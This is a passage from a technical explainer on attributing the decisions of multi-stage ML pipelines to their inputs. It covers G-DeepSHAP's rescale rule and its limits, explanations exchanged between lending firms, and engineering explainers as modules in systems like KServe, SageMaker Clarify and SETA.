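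The way a pipeline calls a model can also affect the model's answers. Delaunay's explainers sent each question in a separate request, but software can send several together to save time. Asking two questions at once changed 15.2% of one model's answers to the first type of question. If a system combines its questions, an explanation based on separate requests could be faithful to the model but wrong about the answer the user received.

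Faithfulness is also different from *plausibility*, which is how well an explanation matches what people expect. Akter et al. point out that closer overlap between a heat map and a tumour doesn't show that the model relies on the tumour. In Delaunay's audit, leave-one-out matched human highlights and clinical warning signs slightly better than SHAP, but did worse on the deletion tests. Dembinsky and colleagues note that people who see an odd explanation can't tell whether the explainer or the model is at fault. They also note that people tend to trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining it closely.

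A faithful explanation is not necessarily useful. Zhou and Shah argue that researchers should test whether explanations improve some practical task, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they asked students whether to trust the husky classifier. Delaunay ran a similar test with language models in place of people. Four models had to predict another model's decisions in 55 planted-rule cases without seeing the rule. The largest was right in 80% of cases, both with no explanation and with SHAP scores. When it also learned whether pairs of words had a positive or negative interaction, it was right in 98%. A second model improved by a similar amount, but the other two improved little or not at all.

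## Explaining a pipeline stage by stage

The methods described so far treat a pipeline as one function and rerun it for every altered input. The main alternative is to explain each stage separately and combine the results. Chen, Lundberg and Lee, whose health-survey example appeared earlier, developed a general method for doing this, called G-DeepSHAP. It extends a rule that DeepLIFT uses to pass scores back through the layers of a neural network. It also works when the stages are different kinds of model, such as a neural network that feeds a set of decision trees.

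### The rescale rule

G-DeepSHAP compares the input with one baseline at a time. For a pipeline with two stages:

1. Run the pipeline on the input and on the baseline, and record the values that pass between the stages.
2. Explain the last stage by dividing the change in the final output among the values that stage receives.
3. Divide each of these scores by the change in the value it belongs to. This gives a rate, the amount of output per unit of that value.
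4. Explain the first stage by dividing the change in each value it produces among the raw features.
5. Multiply the first stage's scores by the rates and add up the results for each feature.

A longer pipeline repeats the last three steps for each earlier stage. With several baselines, the user averages the final scores.

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a 0.30 higher chance of repaying a loan than a baseline applicant. The explanation of the bank's model attributes 0.12 of this difference to the applicant's credit score, which is 60 points higher than the baseline's, or 0.12/60 = 0.002 per point. If the explanation of the credit-score model attributes +80 points to payment history and −20 to recently opened accounts, multiplying by 0.002 gives them scores of +0.16 and −0.04 for the bank's output.

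In symbols, the score of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_j \phi_{i \to j}\,\frac{\psi_j}{\Delta z_j}$$

Here Δzⱼ is the change in intermediate value j, ψⱼ is its score in the last stage, and φᵢ→ⱼ is the share of Δzⱼ that the first stage's explanation gives to feature i. For each j, these shares add up to Δzⱼ, which cancels the division by Δzⱼ. The feature scores therefore add up to the sum of the ψⱼ, which equals the change in the final output. In the example, +0.16 and −0.04 add up to the credit score's 0.12.

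Each stage can have its own explainer, as long as its scores add up to the change in that stage's output. Chen, Lundberg and Lee used TreeSHAP for trees, DeepLIFT for neural networks and the exact formula for linear models. Splitting the problem would take fewer model runs even without these shortcuts. In one of their experiments, three connected lending models use 22 raw features, which form about 4.2 million coalitions. The individual models take 3, 9 and 12 inputs, which form 8 + 512 + 4,096 = 4,616 coalitions in total.

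### One function, several answers

The scores always add up to the right total, but they can divide it differently from the Shapley values for the whole pipeline. Suppose the first stage computes s = x₁·x₂, the second computes s·x₃, and all three inputs go from 0 to 1.

In the second stage, s and x₃ are interchangeable, so each gets 1/2. The value s went from 0 to 1, so the rate is also 1/2. In the first stage, x₁ and x₂ each get half of the change in s, which multiplied by the rate is 1/4 of the output. The three inputs therefore get 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. But the output is x₁·x₂·x₃, which is symmetric in the three inputs, so the exact Shapley values are 1/3 each.

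The results differ because the explanation of the second stage changes s from its baseline value to its final value in one step, which leaves out orders where x₃ changes after x₁ but before x₂. In the full calculation, the last input to change gets all the credit, and x₃ is last in two of the six orders. If x₁ and x₂ must change together, x₃ is last in half of the orders.

The result also depends on how an engineer happened to divide the calculation:

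| How the pipeline computes the product | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂ first, then times x₃ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| x₂·x₃ first, then times x₁ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All in one stage | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

All three pipelines return the same output for every input. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines *implementation invariance* as the requirement that such models get identical attributions. Chen, Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that G-DeepSHAP does not guarantee it. Merging two stages to simplify the code could therefore change the explanations without changing any decisions.

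The rule provably gives exact Shapley values when every stage is linear, except when an intermediate value is the same for the input and the baseline. In that case, the rule sets the rate to zero to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose a stage subtracts expenses from income, and an applicant has 500 more of each than the baseline applicant. The difference is unchanged, so both features get a score of zero, although their exact scores would be equal and opposite. Such matches are rare when the intermediate value can be any number, but common when it is a yes-or-no flag.

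### Thresholds and retrieved documents

A hard threshold shows how far the two approaches can diverge. In the support-desk pipeline, the urgency score is the only input to the rule that chooses a queue. The full message scores 0.70 and the empty one 0.10, so the queue changes from 0 to 1 while the score changes by 0.60. The rate is 1/0.60, and the rule multiplies every word's score by it:

| Scores | "refund" | "reimburse" | "urgent" |
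|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for the urgency score | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.133 |
| Stage by stage, for the queue | 0.389 | 0.389 | 0.222 |
| Whole pipeline, for the queue | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |

The stage-by-stage attributions add up to 1, as they should, but they rank "urgent" last even though it matters most to the queue. With a single baseline, the rule can't correct this ranking, because when only one number passes between two stages, the rule multiplies every attribution by the same rate. The explanation of the decision is therefore the explanation of the score in different units.

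The rate can also become extremely large. Suppose the baseline message scores 0.599 and the actual message 0.601, on either side of the threshold. One word raises the score by 0.300, another lowers it by 0.298, and the effects are additive. The rate is 1/0.002 = 500, so the words get 150 and −149. The exact Shapley values for the queue are 1 and 0, because the first word takes the message over the threshold whether or not the second is present. In an average over 100 baselines, one such case could outweigh all the others.

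Retrieval causes a more basic problem, because the rule needs each stage to pass on a fixed list of numbers. If the baseline message retrieves the refund policy and the actual message retrieves the delivery policy, there is no numerical change to divide by. A user could encode every document in the collection as 1 if the stage retrieved it and 0 if not, but each of those values would come from a threshold or a ranking. Without this encoding, the rule can assign scores to the retrieved documents but not to the words of the query.

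### A bank that buys its scores

Chen, Lundberg and Lee's main application is a chain of models that belong to different companies. Banks often use credit or fraud scores that outside firms produce with their own models. Explaining the bank's model alone would show an applicant that a low credit score counted against them, but not what lowered the score.

They simulated this situation with public data on homeowners who had applied for a line of credit. As Chen, Lundberg and Lee describe in an earlier version of the paper, a "fraud" model made of decision trees received three features about when the applicant had opened credit accounts. A "credit" model, a neural network, received nine features about payment history and existing accounts. The bank's model, also made of trees, received both models' scores and the remaining ten features. All three models learned to predict whether the applicant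 would repay. The bank's model ranked a randomly chosen applicant who repaid above one who didn't about 68% of the time.

For a real chain, they propose that the companies exchange attributions instead of models:

1. The bank explains its own model and finds how much the fraud and credit scores contributed.
2. It sends each contribution to the company that supplied the score.
3. Each company uses the rescale rule to divide the contribution among its own features, and returns the result.
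4. The bank combines the results into one explanation for the applicant.

The companies have to use the same baselines, so each must hold data on the same comparison applicants. The bank also has to send a separate contribution for each baseline, because the credit company divides by a different change in score each time. With 100 baselines, the bank sends 100 numbers per score for each applicant.

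In the simulation, the explanation of the bank's model alone ranked the fraud and credit scores as extremely important. The explanation of the whole chain showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the number of months since the last missed payment. Surprisingly, a *low* number of months counted in the applicant's favour. A likely reason is that the dataset uses a negative code for people who have never missed a payment, so a low value doesn't always mean a recent missed payment.

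Chen, Lundberg and Lee then used each method to explain the predictions for 1,000 applicants and replaced the five highest- or lowest-scoring features. G-DeepSHAP did about as well on this test as the best whole-pipeline methods, KernelSHAP and IME (an earlier Shapley sampling method by Štrumbelj and Kononenko), and was several orders of magnitude faster than both. It did much better than LIME and was about ten times as fast.

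This is good evidence that the method finds important features quickly, but weaker evidence about the sizes of the scores, since the test depends only on which five features rank highest. The experiment also did not test whether companies would agree to the exchange, since none took part.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee argue that whole-pipeline methods are impractical here because a single institution would need access to all three models. They are right if the companies refuse outside queries, but KernelSHAP needs only black-box access, so a credit company could return scores for altered records while keeping its model private. The bank would still need the raw credit data and would have to pay for a very large number of queries.

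Exchanging attributions may not keep the models entirely private either. If the credit model were linear and the bank knew an applicant's data, the bank could calculate a feature's weight by dividing its contribution to the credit score by the change in that feature. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) studies a related risk in a fraud model trained by three simulated institutions, and adds random noise to the model's TreeSHAP scores, which leaves the predictions unchanged. In a chain, however, the noise would reach the applicant's explanation, and the scores would no longer add up exactly.

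If an upstream company refuses to take part, the bank could try to estimate the missing attributions from data. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) proposes a pretrained network that estimates Shapley-style attributions without access to the model. Such an estimate may show which features are associated with high scores, but it can't establish which of two closely correlated features the hidden model uses.

### A neural network that feeds decision trees

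Chen, Lundberg and Lee also tested the rescale rule on images. They trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits, removed its last layer and fed the resulting 100 outputs into a tree model, which classified each digit as zero or not with 99.8% accuracy. Neither TreeSHAP nor DeepLIFT can explain this combination alone, and a person couldn't interpret scores for the 100 outputs. The rescale rule passes TreeSHAP's scores for those outputs back through the network to the 784 pixels.

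They compared G-DeepSHAP with IME, KernelSHAP and LIME, which each used 100,000 samples per explanation. When they replaced the top 10% of pixels, G-DeepSHAP did better than KernelSHAP and LIME and about as well as IME, and it ran about ten times as fast as the whole-pipeline methods. They suggest that the package's default penalty on coefficients may have affected KernelSHAP's result. They repeated the test on 20 random draws of five images each.

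These results are somewhat reassuring about thresholds, because decision trees are made of them. But the tree models in these experiments sum the outputs of many trees, so crossing one threshold usually changes the output only slightly. The experiments don't cover a case like the support desk's queue, which depends on a single threshold.

A third experiment used a model that predicted deaths among participants in a US health survey, and added a stage that measured how wrong each prediction was. Chen, Lundberg and Lee simulated a data error by recording weight in pounds instead of kilograms in two of the later survey releases. The error was not obvious from attributions for the predictions, but attributions for how wrong the predictions were made it obvious for people who had died, because the inflated weights made the model wrongly confident that they would live. The error was still hard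 to see for survivors, because the inflated weights made correct predictions more confident. In this experiment, G-DeepSHAP was about 100 times as fast as the whole-pipeline methods.

They describe the method as a biased approximation that trades accuracy for speed, best suited to debugging and to finding patterns worth further study. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest running an exact method to completion or using a model that people can interpret directly. This advice fits awkwardly with their main example, lending, which is a high-stakes decision. They answer that neither option is feasible when several companies own the models. That may justify using the method when nothing better is available, but an applicant would still need to know that the scores are approximate.

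### Software that passes scores back

Preprocessing stages often have no explainer, so software uses fixed rules to pass scores through them. Besides the simple rules described earlier, CaTabRa has one for linear transformations, such as principal component analysis, which replace the original columns with weighted sums of them. CaTabRa divides each sum's score among the original columns in proportion to the size of their weights, ignoring the values in the row being explained.

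Suppose a stage adds two columns together, and a customer differs from the baseline only in the first. The rescale rule gives the first column all the credit. CaTabRa's rule gives each column half, even though the second matches the baseline.

Driverless AI, a commercial tool from H2O.ai, uses an even simpler rule. It divides the score of each new feature equally among the original features used to build it. If the tool computes income per family member, income and family size always get equal shares of its score, whichever of them made the applicant unusual. *Original Feature Importance Explainer for MOJO Models (Naive Shapley method) Demo* describes the results as approximations.

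Some stages have no usable rule. The Nystroem transformation, for example, replaces each row's columns with new features built from the row's similarity to a sample of training rows. For such stages, CaTabRa falls back on running KernelSHAP on the whole pipeline, which is slower, though a developer can also write a rule for a new type of stage. The fallback removes the errors that come from the fixed rules, so a user can also run it on a few cases to check the faster scores.

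Two systems from 2026 avoid passing scores back. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) explains a credit-risk system in which five models feed a neural network. It wraps the whole pipeline in one function and applies permutation sampling to that function, because an explanation of one of the five models would describe a model that doesn't make the decision. With 17 features and 200 background rows, each order of adding the features takes about 3,400 pipeline runs. This is practical for small models that one team controls.

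*Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) instead explains the two stages of its pipeline separately. Five networks process heart ultrasound videos, and further models combine their ten output probabilities into a diagnosis. Heat maps show which regions each network responded to, and SHAP scores show how much each probability affected the diagnosis. Without a rule for combining the heat maps with the SHAP scores, a doctor can't tell how much a particular region affected the diagnosis.

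### Errors in longer chains

Chen, Lundberg and Lee's main tests used short chains. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) study what happens as chains of companies get longer. They assume that each company explains its model with a linear approximation, much as LIME does. The next company multiplies the slopes it receives by the slopes of its own model. This resembles the rescale rule, but uses the effects of small changes instead of the whole change from a baseline.

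Each company estimates its slopes from a limited number of samples, so each explanation contains some error. For a single chain of d companies, Hopkins and colleagues prove that the expected squared error at the end can be as large as $C^{d-1}$ times the error in the first company's explanation, plus a term for the errors added along the way. The constant C depends on how strongly each model responds to its inputs and how noisy the explanations are. If C is 2, a chain of five companies could multiply the first error by 16. If C is below 1, the first error shrinks along the chain.

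They then simulated chains of small neural networks and compared the combined explanations with LIME run on the whole chain. The two became less similar as the chains got longer and as each model drew on more upstream models. Someone trying to reverse a decision would also usually have to change more by following a combined explanation than by following the whole-chain one.

Part of this gap is probably sampling noise. Each LIME explanation used only 50 or 100 samples, although Hopkins and colleagues note that hundreds or thousands are typical, and the whole-chain explanations were noisy too. TreeSHAP does not sample coalitions, so a chain of tree models would avoid this noise, but it would still have the errors that come from treating each stage separately.

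*From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu, 2026) compares the results of a chain of slopes with estimated Shapley values. The paper's models output how much of each share to hold. The chain starts with SHAP scores for those holdings and carries them through the amount of trading, the returns and the volatility to the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk. The results had a correlation with the Shapley values of about 0.76 for a tree model and 0.90 for a neural network. A high correlation means that the two methods largely agree on which features helped and which hurt, but the sizes of their scores could still differ.

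Some features had little effect on the holdings but caused a lot of trading, and they looked harmful only after Liang and colleagues subtracted trading costs. An explanation of the model alone would not have shown this. However, the scores for individual features and years were noisy. About 10% were statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance alone.

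They also used the scores to adjust the models' inputs, increasing those that had helped in earlier years and reducing those that had hurt. From 2006 to 2024, this raised the neural network's Sharpe ratio after costs from 0.58 to 0.83, mainly by halving trading. The improvement shows that the scores contained useful information, but a simpler rule that reduced trading might have produced some of the same gain.

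## Building the explainer as a separate module

Rerunning the whole pipeline avoids the errors that come from combining stage-by-stage explanations, but the software to do this has to be built. It would be convenient to attach the explainer as a separate module, as many companies already do with monitors for their machine-learning systems, although a perturbation explainer needs much more from the pipeline than a monitor does.

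### One recorded value out of eight

Attaching either kind of module takes *instrumentation*, which is code that records or changes what passes between the stages of a running system. A monitor only has to record. It can calculate how long each stage took from the *trace* of one run, which is the record of what each stage received and returned. It can also detect *drift*, a gradual change in the data, from many traces. *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical design. The model answers requests, and the system sends a copy of each request and response to separate programs that check for drift and unusual inputs. These programs run asynchronously, so a slow one doesn't delay the response.

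When the support desk receives the message with "refund", "reimburse" and "urgent", the trace contains v(ABC) = 0.70. To get the other seven values, someone has to run the pipeline on seven messages that no customer wrote. Messages from other customers can't supply these values, because a real message without "urgent" usually differs in many other ways too.

The one exception is an explainer that uses the regression described earlier, which can estimate conditional SHAP scores from stored inputs and outputs. This explainer could run alongside the drift monitor without calling the pipeline, but conditional scores can't show which of several correlated features the pipeline uses.

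### What the explainer has to control

Any other perturbation explainer has to drive every stage between the perturbation point and the readout. This leads to five requirements:

- *Write access.* The explainer must be able to insert altered messages at the perturbation point.
- *Control of the later stages.* Each stage up to the readout has to run on the altered message, and the explainer has to know which output belongs to which coalition. If another company runs one of the stages, it has to agree.
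- *Fixed versions and seeds.* All the runs need the same models, rules and stored data. Explaining last month's decision takes last month's versions.
- *Isolation from side effects.* A run must not change anything outside itself, such as a bank balance.
- *Capacity.* If one explanation takes 1,000 pipeline runs, explaining one message in every thousand doubles the pipeline's work.

Side effects are the most dangerous of these to overlook. Suppose the support desk emails the customer an acknowledgement of every message and texts an employee whenever a message enters the urgent queue. Three of the eight coalitions, including the original message, reach that queue. Running the other seven on the live system would send the customer seven more emails and the employee two more texts.

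The simplest protection is to stop each run at the readout, before any action. This works for the queue, but not if the output depends on the result of an action. For example, the pipeline might send a refund request to a payment company and then write a reply that depends on whether the refund succeeded. The explainer then needs a stand-in for the payment stage. The stand-in can return the recorded answer whenever an altered message produces the same request as the original. But if deleting a word changes the amount from £40 to £400, there is no recorded answer. The stand-in's answer is then a guess, and the attribution depends partly on that guess.

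Running the explainer can contaminate the logs, which is a less visible side effect. If the pipeline records altered messages as ordinary traffic, a drift monitor may raise an alarm about thousands of strange messages. A company that trains new models on its logs could also train them on messages that nobody sent.

### A separate endpoint for explanations

Klaise and colleagues propose running the explainer as a separate program with its own *endpoint*, an address that accepts requests. When the "explain" endpoint receives a request, the explainer repeatedly calls the model's "predict" endpoint with altered inputs and builds an explanation from the predictions it returns. They implemented this with Anchors, a method that looks for a set of features sufficient to keep a prediction the same. LIME and SHAP need the same kind of access to predictions.

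With this arrangement, an engineer can replace the explainer without changing the model. The explainer still depends on "predict", because every altered input goes through it. It can also explain only what that endpoint returns. If the support desk's endpoint returns the urgency score and another program assigns the queue, the explainer can't explain the queue assignment.

The explainer can call either the live model or what Klaise and colleagues call a "carbon copy" of it. With the live model, the platform can start more servers when explanations add load. This may be too slow for large models, since downloading a model of 5 to 30 gigabytes takes a while, as Cox, Sun and colleagues (2020) note in *Serverless inferencing on Kubernetes*. Using a copy protects customers from the extra load on the model, but the rest of the pipeline isn't copied, so both versions may still query the same customer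 database.

Cox and colleagues describe KFServing, an open-source system for running models on clusters of servers. It lets engineers test a new model safely by sending it a small share of the traffic, such as 10%, while the old model handles the rest. If the explainer's calls go through the same routing, one explanation can mix results from both models. Occlusion takes 21 runs for a twenty-word message, so with a 10% share, the chance that both models answer at least one is about 89%. To avoid this, the explainer has to call one version directly.

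#### Does the altered input pass through preprocessing?

KFServing divides a service into a *predictor*, which runs the model, and two optional parts: a *transformer*, which converts data before and after the model, and an *explainer*. In one of Cox and colleagues' examples, the transformer turns words into embeddings. They don't specify whether the explainer's calls pass through it, and there are three possibilities:

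| Path of an altered input | What the scores describe |
|---|---|
| explainer → transformer → predictor | words, including any effect of the transformer |
| transformer (once) → explainer → predictor | numbers in the embeddings |
| explainer → predictor, with raw words | nothing useful, because the model expects embeddings |

The last path should produce an error with text, but it might not with images, because a photograph has the same shape before and after a transformer rescales its pixel values. The model would accept the unscaled photograph, and the explainer would return plausible scores for inputs the model was never meant to receive.

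KFServing, now called KServe, still has a separate predictor, transformer and explainer, and as of 2026 it runs generative models as well as predictive ones. KServe's *InferenceService Explainer* says that the explainer generates similar inputs and sends them to the model server. This suggests that the calls skip the transformer, but it doesn't rule out a configuration in which the transformer receives them first. KServe's Python software records separate times for preprocessing, explanation and prediction, so a user can check by counting the preprocessing records. If an explanation with 1,000 altered inputs adds 1,000 of these records to the transformer's log, every input passed through the transformer.

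The same question arises for a pipeline with several models. KServe's *Data Plane* describes the three parts as serving a single model, and users combine several such services to build an ensemble. KServe's *Control Plane API* has a separate object for this, the inference graph. An explainer attached to one service explains only that service's model, so explaining the whole graph requires sending the altered inputs to the graph's own address. What the explainer explains therefore depends on which model or graph it is configured to call. In an example from Seldon's *Explainability*, the documentation for a competing platform, one line of configuration names the model.

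#### Explaining a whole decision service

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) applies LIME and SHAP to whole *decision services*, which combine business rules with one or more models, and treats everything inside as one black box. This is the right scope for explaining the support desk's queue. But such services may have no training data, so the toolkit's version of LIME can't rely on it to choose realistic replacement values. Instead, it adds random noise to each number, with a standard deviation of 1% of the number's value.

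That choice suits smooth models better than rules. Suppose a service approves anyone who earns at least 30,000, and an applicant earns 50,000. The noise has a standard deviation of 500, so the threshold is 40 standard deviations away and practically no sample will cross it. When too few samples give a positive decision, the toolkit alters more features at once and doubles the number of samples, but the published method doesn't make the individual changes larger. Under the same formula, a value of zero never changes.

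KServe can run the TrustyAI explainer in its own container beside a predictor. There it explains only that predictor's model, although TrustyAI was designed to explain whole services.

### Clarify and its separate model server

In *Amazon SageMaker Clarify*, Hardt, Chen and colleagues (2021) explain that they chose KernelSHAP for this Amazon Web Services product because it works with any model that returns a score. TreeSHAP is faster, but it needs the model's internals, and Clarify had to work with whatever models customers brought.

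For each job, Clarify starts separate servers with a copy of the customer's model, so Clarify's requests don't slow the live model or distort its monitoring statistics. This setup adds latency because every request has to cross a network. Running the model inside the explainer would avoid this, but some customers' models can't run there. Separate servers also let customers choose the number of machines for the explainer and the model independently.

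Hardt and colleagues timed Clarify on copies of a small table of credit applications, using one machine for the explainer and one for the model:

| Records explained | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 minutes | $0.13 |
| 10,000 | 90 minutes | $0.71 |
| 100,000 | 811 minutes | $6.43 |

With two machines for the explainer and two for the model, 100,000 records took 197 minutes. Doubling the machines cut the time to a quarter because the single-machine version had left some processor cores idle. Adding only explainer machines eventually stopped helping because the model couldn't return predictions any faster. One model server for every one or two explainer machines worked well.

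Clarify also retries failed requests. This is harmless when the model only calculates a score, but if a request also issues a refund, retrying it after a lost reply could issue the refund twice.

In this design, it is easy to miss where in the pipeline the explainer perturbs the data. In Hardt and colleagues' credit example, the most important feature was "A61", a code for very low savings. An earlier step had one-hot encoded the categories, so the explainer scored the encoded columns. A customer who wanted one score for savings would have to put the encoding inside the model's container, so that it ran on Clarify's requests.

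Zopa, a British lender, runs its fraud model in real time but uses Clarify to compute the explanations in a separate internal environment, because they need a lot of computation and can wait. Clarify starts a temporary copy of the model, requests millions of predictions for altered records and stores the SHAP scores. Zopa's data scientists then send underwriters the features that contributed most to each high fraud score.

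Clarify can also monitor attributions over time. It ranks the features by their average importance in new data and compares the ranking with an earlier one. To do this, it puts the features' earlier scores in the new order, divides the score in position i by log₂(i + 1), and adds up the results. It then divides this total by the same total for the earlier order, and a result below 0.90 triggers an alert. Suppose the earlier scores were 0.233, 0.233 and 0.133 for "refund", "reimburse" and "urgent", and "urgent" moved to first place. The result would be 0.397/0.447 = 0.89, which would trigger an alert. If every score fell by half but the order stayed the same, the result would be 1.

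#### From minutes to seconds, and then to maintenance

In October 2022, AWS added explanations on request to SageMaker Clarify, which AWS said would cut the wait "from minutes to seconds or less" (*Amazon SageMaker Clarify now can provide near real-time explanations for ML predictions*, 2022). According to AWS's *Online explainability with SageMaker Clarify*, the explainer runs on the same machine as the model and calls it there. This removes much of the delay, but explanations and ordinary predictions from that endpoint compete for the machine's computing resources.

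The number of predictions still limits what is possible. According to AWS's *Synthetic dataset*, this number is the number of background records times the number of samples. A request fails if it takes more than 60 seconds, according to AWS's *Troubleshooting guide*. With 1,000 samples and one background record, a model that handles predictions one after another has 60 milliseconds for each. With 100 background records, it has 0.6 milliseconds. Batches help a fast model, but a pipeline that takes a second per run could complete only 60 runs in sequence.

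AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can still use it, but AWS's *Clarify availability change* announces no plans for new features. AWS has also closed its monitoring tool to new customers, according to its *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*. For explanations, AWS recommends the open-source SHAP library, which Clarify uses internally, and provides example code. The algorithm is still available, but new users have to decide for themselves which function to pass to it, where that function runs and what else it interacts with.

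### X-SYS, a plan for interactive explanations

*X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general plan for systems in which people explore explanations interactively. The plan has five components: user interfaces, explanation services, model services, data services, and a layer that coordinates requests and controls access. The components communicate through fixed message formats, so a team can change one without rewriting the others.

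X-SYS assigns particular components to store versions of the models, data and settings, which the system needs in order to compare two models or return to an old explanation. For speed, X-SYS relies on caching and doing slow work in advance. Labarta and colleagues cite research suggesting that a system should respond within about one second to avoid interrupting a user's train of thought. Their system, SemanticLens, prepares descriptions of a network's internal components beforehand, so a user's search only has to compare stored results.

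This works less well for perturbation, because nobody can prepare for every input a user might alter. SemanticLens does let users change the network's internal components and see the effect immediately. In one example, the model misclassified a photograph of a melanoma after the word "regular" was added to it. Switching off one component that responded to text restored the diagnosis. But this needs access to the model's internals and tests a component of the network instead of a part of the input.

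Labarta and colleagues treat the model as an external service. They don't separate a model from the lookups and rules around it, so a team that wanted to explain a queue would still have to wrap those stages into the service and isolate their side effects. They have tried the plan on one system, and they acknowledge that they haven't tested whether it helps designers or measured its speed under realistic load. Limited testing is common in the field. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde reviewed 44 studies of tools for responsible AI in production and found many architectures and prototypes but fewer evaluations in realistic settings.

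### SETA: replaying a pipeline to find the faulty module

*SETA*, the framework for finding faulty components, comes closer to the instrumentation that a whole-pipeline explainer needs. It adds a small piece of code, called a *hook*, to each module to record the module's inputs, its outputs and which modules ran next. In a *replay*, SETA then runs a recorded case again with a chosen change and everything else held fixed. It lines up the two traces and checks each module's outputs against rules that should still hold after the change, so no one has to know the correct answer in advance. For example, adding fog to a photograph shouldn't change the number that a model reads on a speed sign.

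The replay uses the same routing rules, but the route can change. For example, if fog hides a speed sign from the object detector, the module that reads speed signs never runs.

SETA scores each module by how often it breaks a rule when the system fails. For module i, the *failure contribution* is

$$FC_i = \frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{g} Z_i(x,g)\,\mathbb{1}[S(x,g)=0]}{\sum_{x}\sum_{g}\mathbb{1}[S(x,g)=0]}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{FC_i}{\sum_j FC_j}$$

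Here x is an input, g is a change to it, and Z is 1 if the module broke a rule. S is 0 if any module broke a rule, which counts as a failure even if the final output is correct. The second formula rescales the contributions so that they add up to 1. If 100 cases fail, and the detector breaks a rule in 80 and a classifier in 40, their contributions are 0.8 and 0.4, and their final scores are 0.67 and 0.33.

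The main test used a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. An object detector finds signs and signals in photographs, and five classifiers read the details of particular types. Only two of the classifiers ran during the test. These are some of the published scores:

| Change to the photograph | Object detector | Speed-sign classifier | Main-signal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
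| Snow | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Motion blur | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Fog | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Brightness | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The detector had the highest score for all ten published types of change, which suggests it is the first module to improve. The sizes of the scores are harder to interpret. According to the formula, each row should add up to 1, but the snow row adds up to 0.38 and the brightness row to 1.05, so the table probably reports some other quantity.

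The comparison is also uneven. The detector has to pass four checks, including one on the exact position of each object, whereas a classifier only has to return the same label. But SETA's algorithm adds to a classifier's count whenever the classifier runs in only one of the two traces. If the detector misses a sign in the fog, the classifier's count also rises, even though it never received the foggy image. The paper acknowledges that its scores measure correlation with failure and don't prove which module caused it.

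A simpler test used three separate image classifiers whose accuracy was known. SETA estimated each one's accuracy to within 2 percentage points. Its lowest estimate was 81.3%, for the custom network, but the older network VGG16 was slightly worse, with a true accuracy of 79.8% compared with the custom network's 80.0%.

SETA attributes faults to modules rather than outputs to input features. It can show that the detector is sensitive to fog, but not which part of a photograph led to a particular decision. A feature explainer could still reuse SETA's hooks and replay, perturbing coalitions of image regions instead of adding fog and snow. The rail test used stored photographs, so replaying a case had no effect outside the computer. A pipeline that sends emails or moves money would also need the stand-ins described earlier.

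### Ways to run less of the pipeline

#### Reusing saved results

An explainer can reuse a stage's saved result whenever the stage would receive the same input again. In the earlier example, looking up the customer's record takes most of the 17 minutes that 1,000 runs need. If the lookup depends only on an order number in the message, its input is always either that number or nothing, so it needs to run only twice. Two lookups and 1,000 model runs take about 1.7 minutes, and the scores are identical to those from the full pipeline.

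Reuse saves little when a stage reads the whole message, because almost every coalition gives that stage a different input.

#### Explaining a sample offline

A company can instead explain a sample of past cases on separate machines. Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, store SHAP results and preprocessing settings with each version of a model that predicts heart disease. TreeSHAP took 0.1 to 3.4 seconds to explain 300 records for their tree models. A perturbation method would take much longer on a slow pipeline, but customers would not have to wait for it.

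A sample can show what the pipeline usually relies on, but it doesn't help a customer whose case isn't in it, and it easily misses rare faults. If a fault affects one message in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 messages has less than a 10% chance of including an affected message. To explain any past case on request, the company has to keep the old versions of every stage, along with the data they used.

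#### Training a cheaper substitute

Another option is to train a fast model to imitate the pipeline and then perturb that model's inputs. If the training data consists only of recorded traffic, the substitute may behave differently from the pipeline on altered inputs. In the earlier web-form example, where two columns always agree, a substitute could match every real output and still use the wrong column.

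Training the substitute on altered inputs fixes this, but the pipeline has to produce the output for each one. If training takes 100,000 pipeline runs, that is as many as 100 explanations at 1,000 runs each, so the substitute saves computation only if the company needs more than 100 explanations. It also needs new training data whenever a stage changes. Its attributions describe the substitute itself, so it is sensible to compare a few of them with attributions from the real pipeline.

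#### Building the explanation into the model

The last approach removes the separate module. *ONNXExplainer* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) puts a neural network and the calculation of its attributions into a single file. Software that runs finished networks usually keeps only the forward calculation, so *ONNXExplainer* adds the backward calculation that DeepLIFT needs to approximate Shapley values. The explanation and the model then always have the same version, and there are no altered requests to isolate.

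Zhao and colleagues also save time by storing results for the baselines. With five baselines, the standard SHAP software runs the network ten times per explanation, five times on the baselines and five times on the same input. Their method runs the network once, on the input, and reuses the stored results. They report speed improvements of up to 500% on four image networks.

Unlike perturbation methods, this method needs the network's weights. It also covers only the calculations inside the file. The support desk could use it to get quick scores for a neural urgency model, but those scores wouldn't account for the customer lookup or the rule that assigns the queue.

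## Prompts, retrieved documents and generated text

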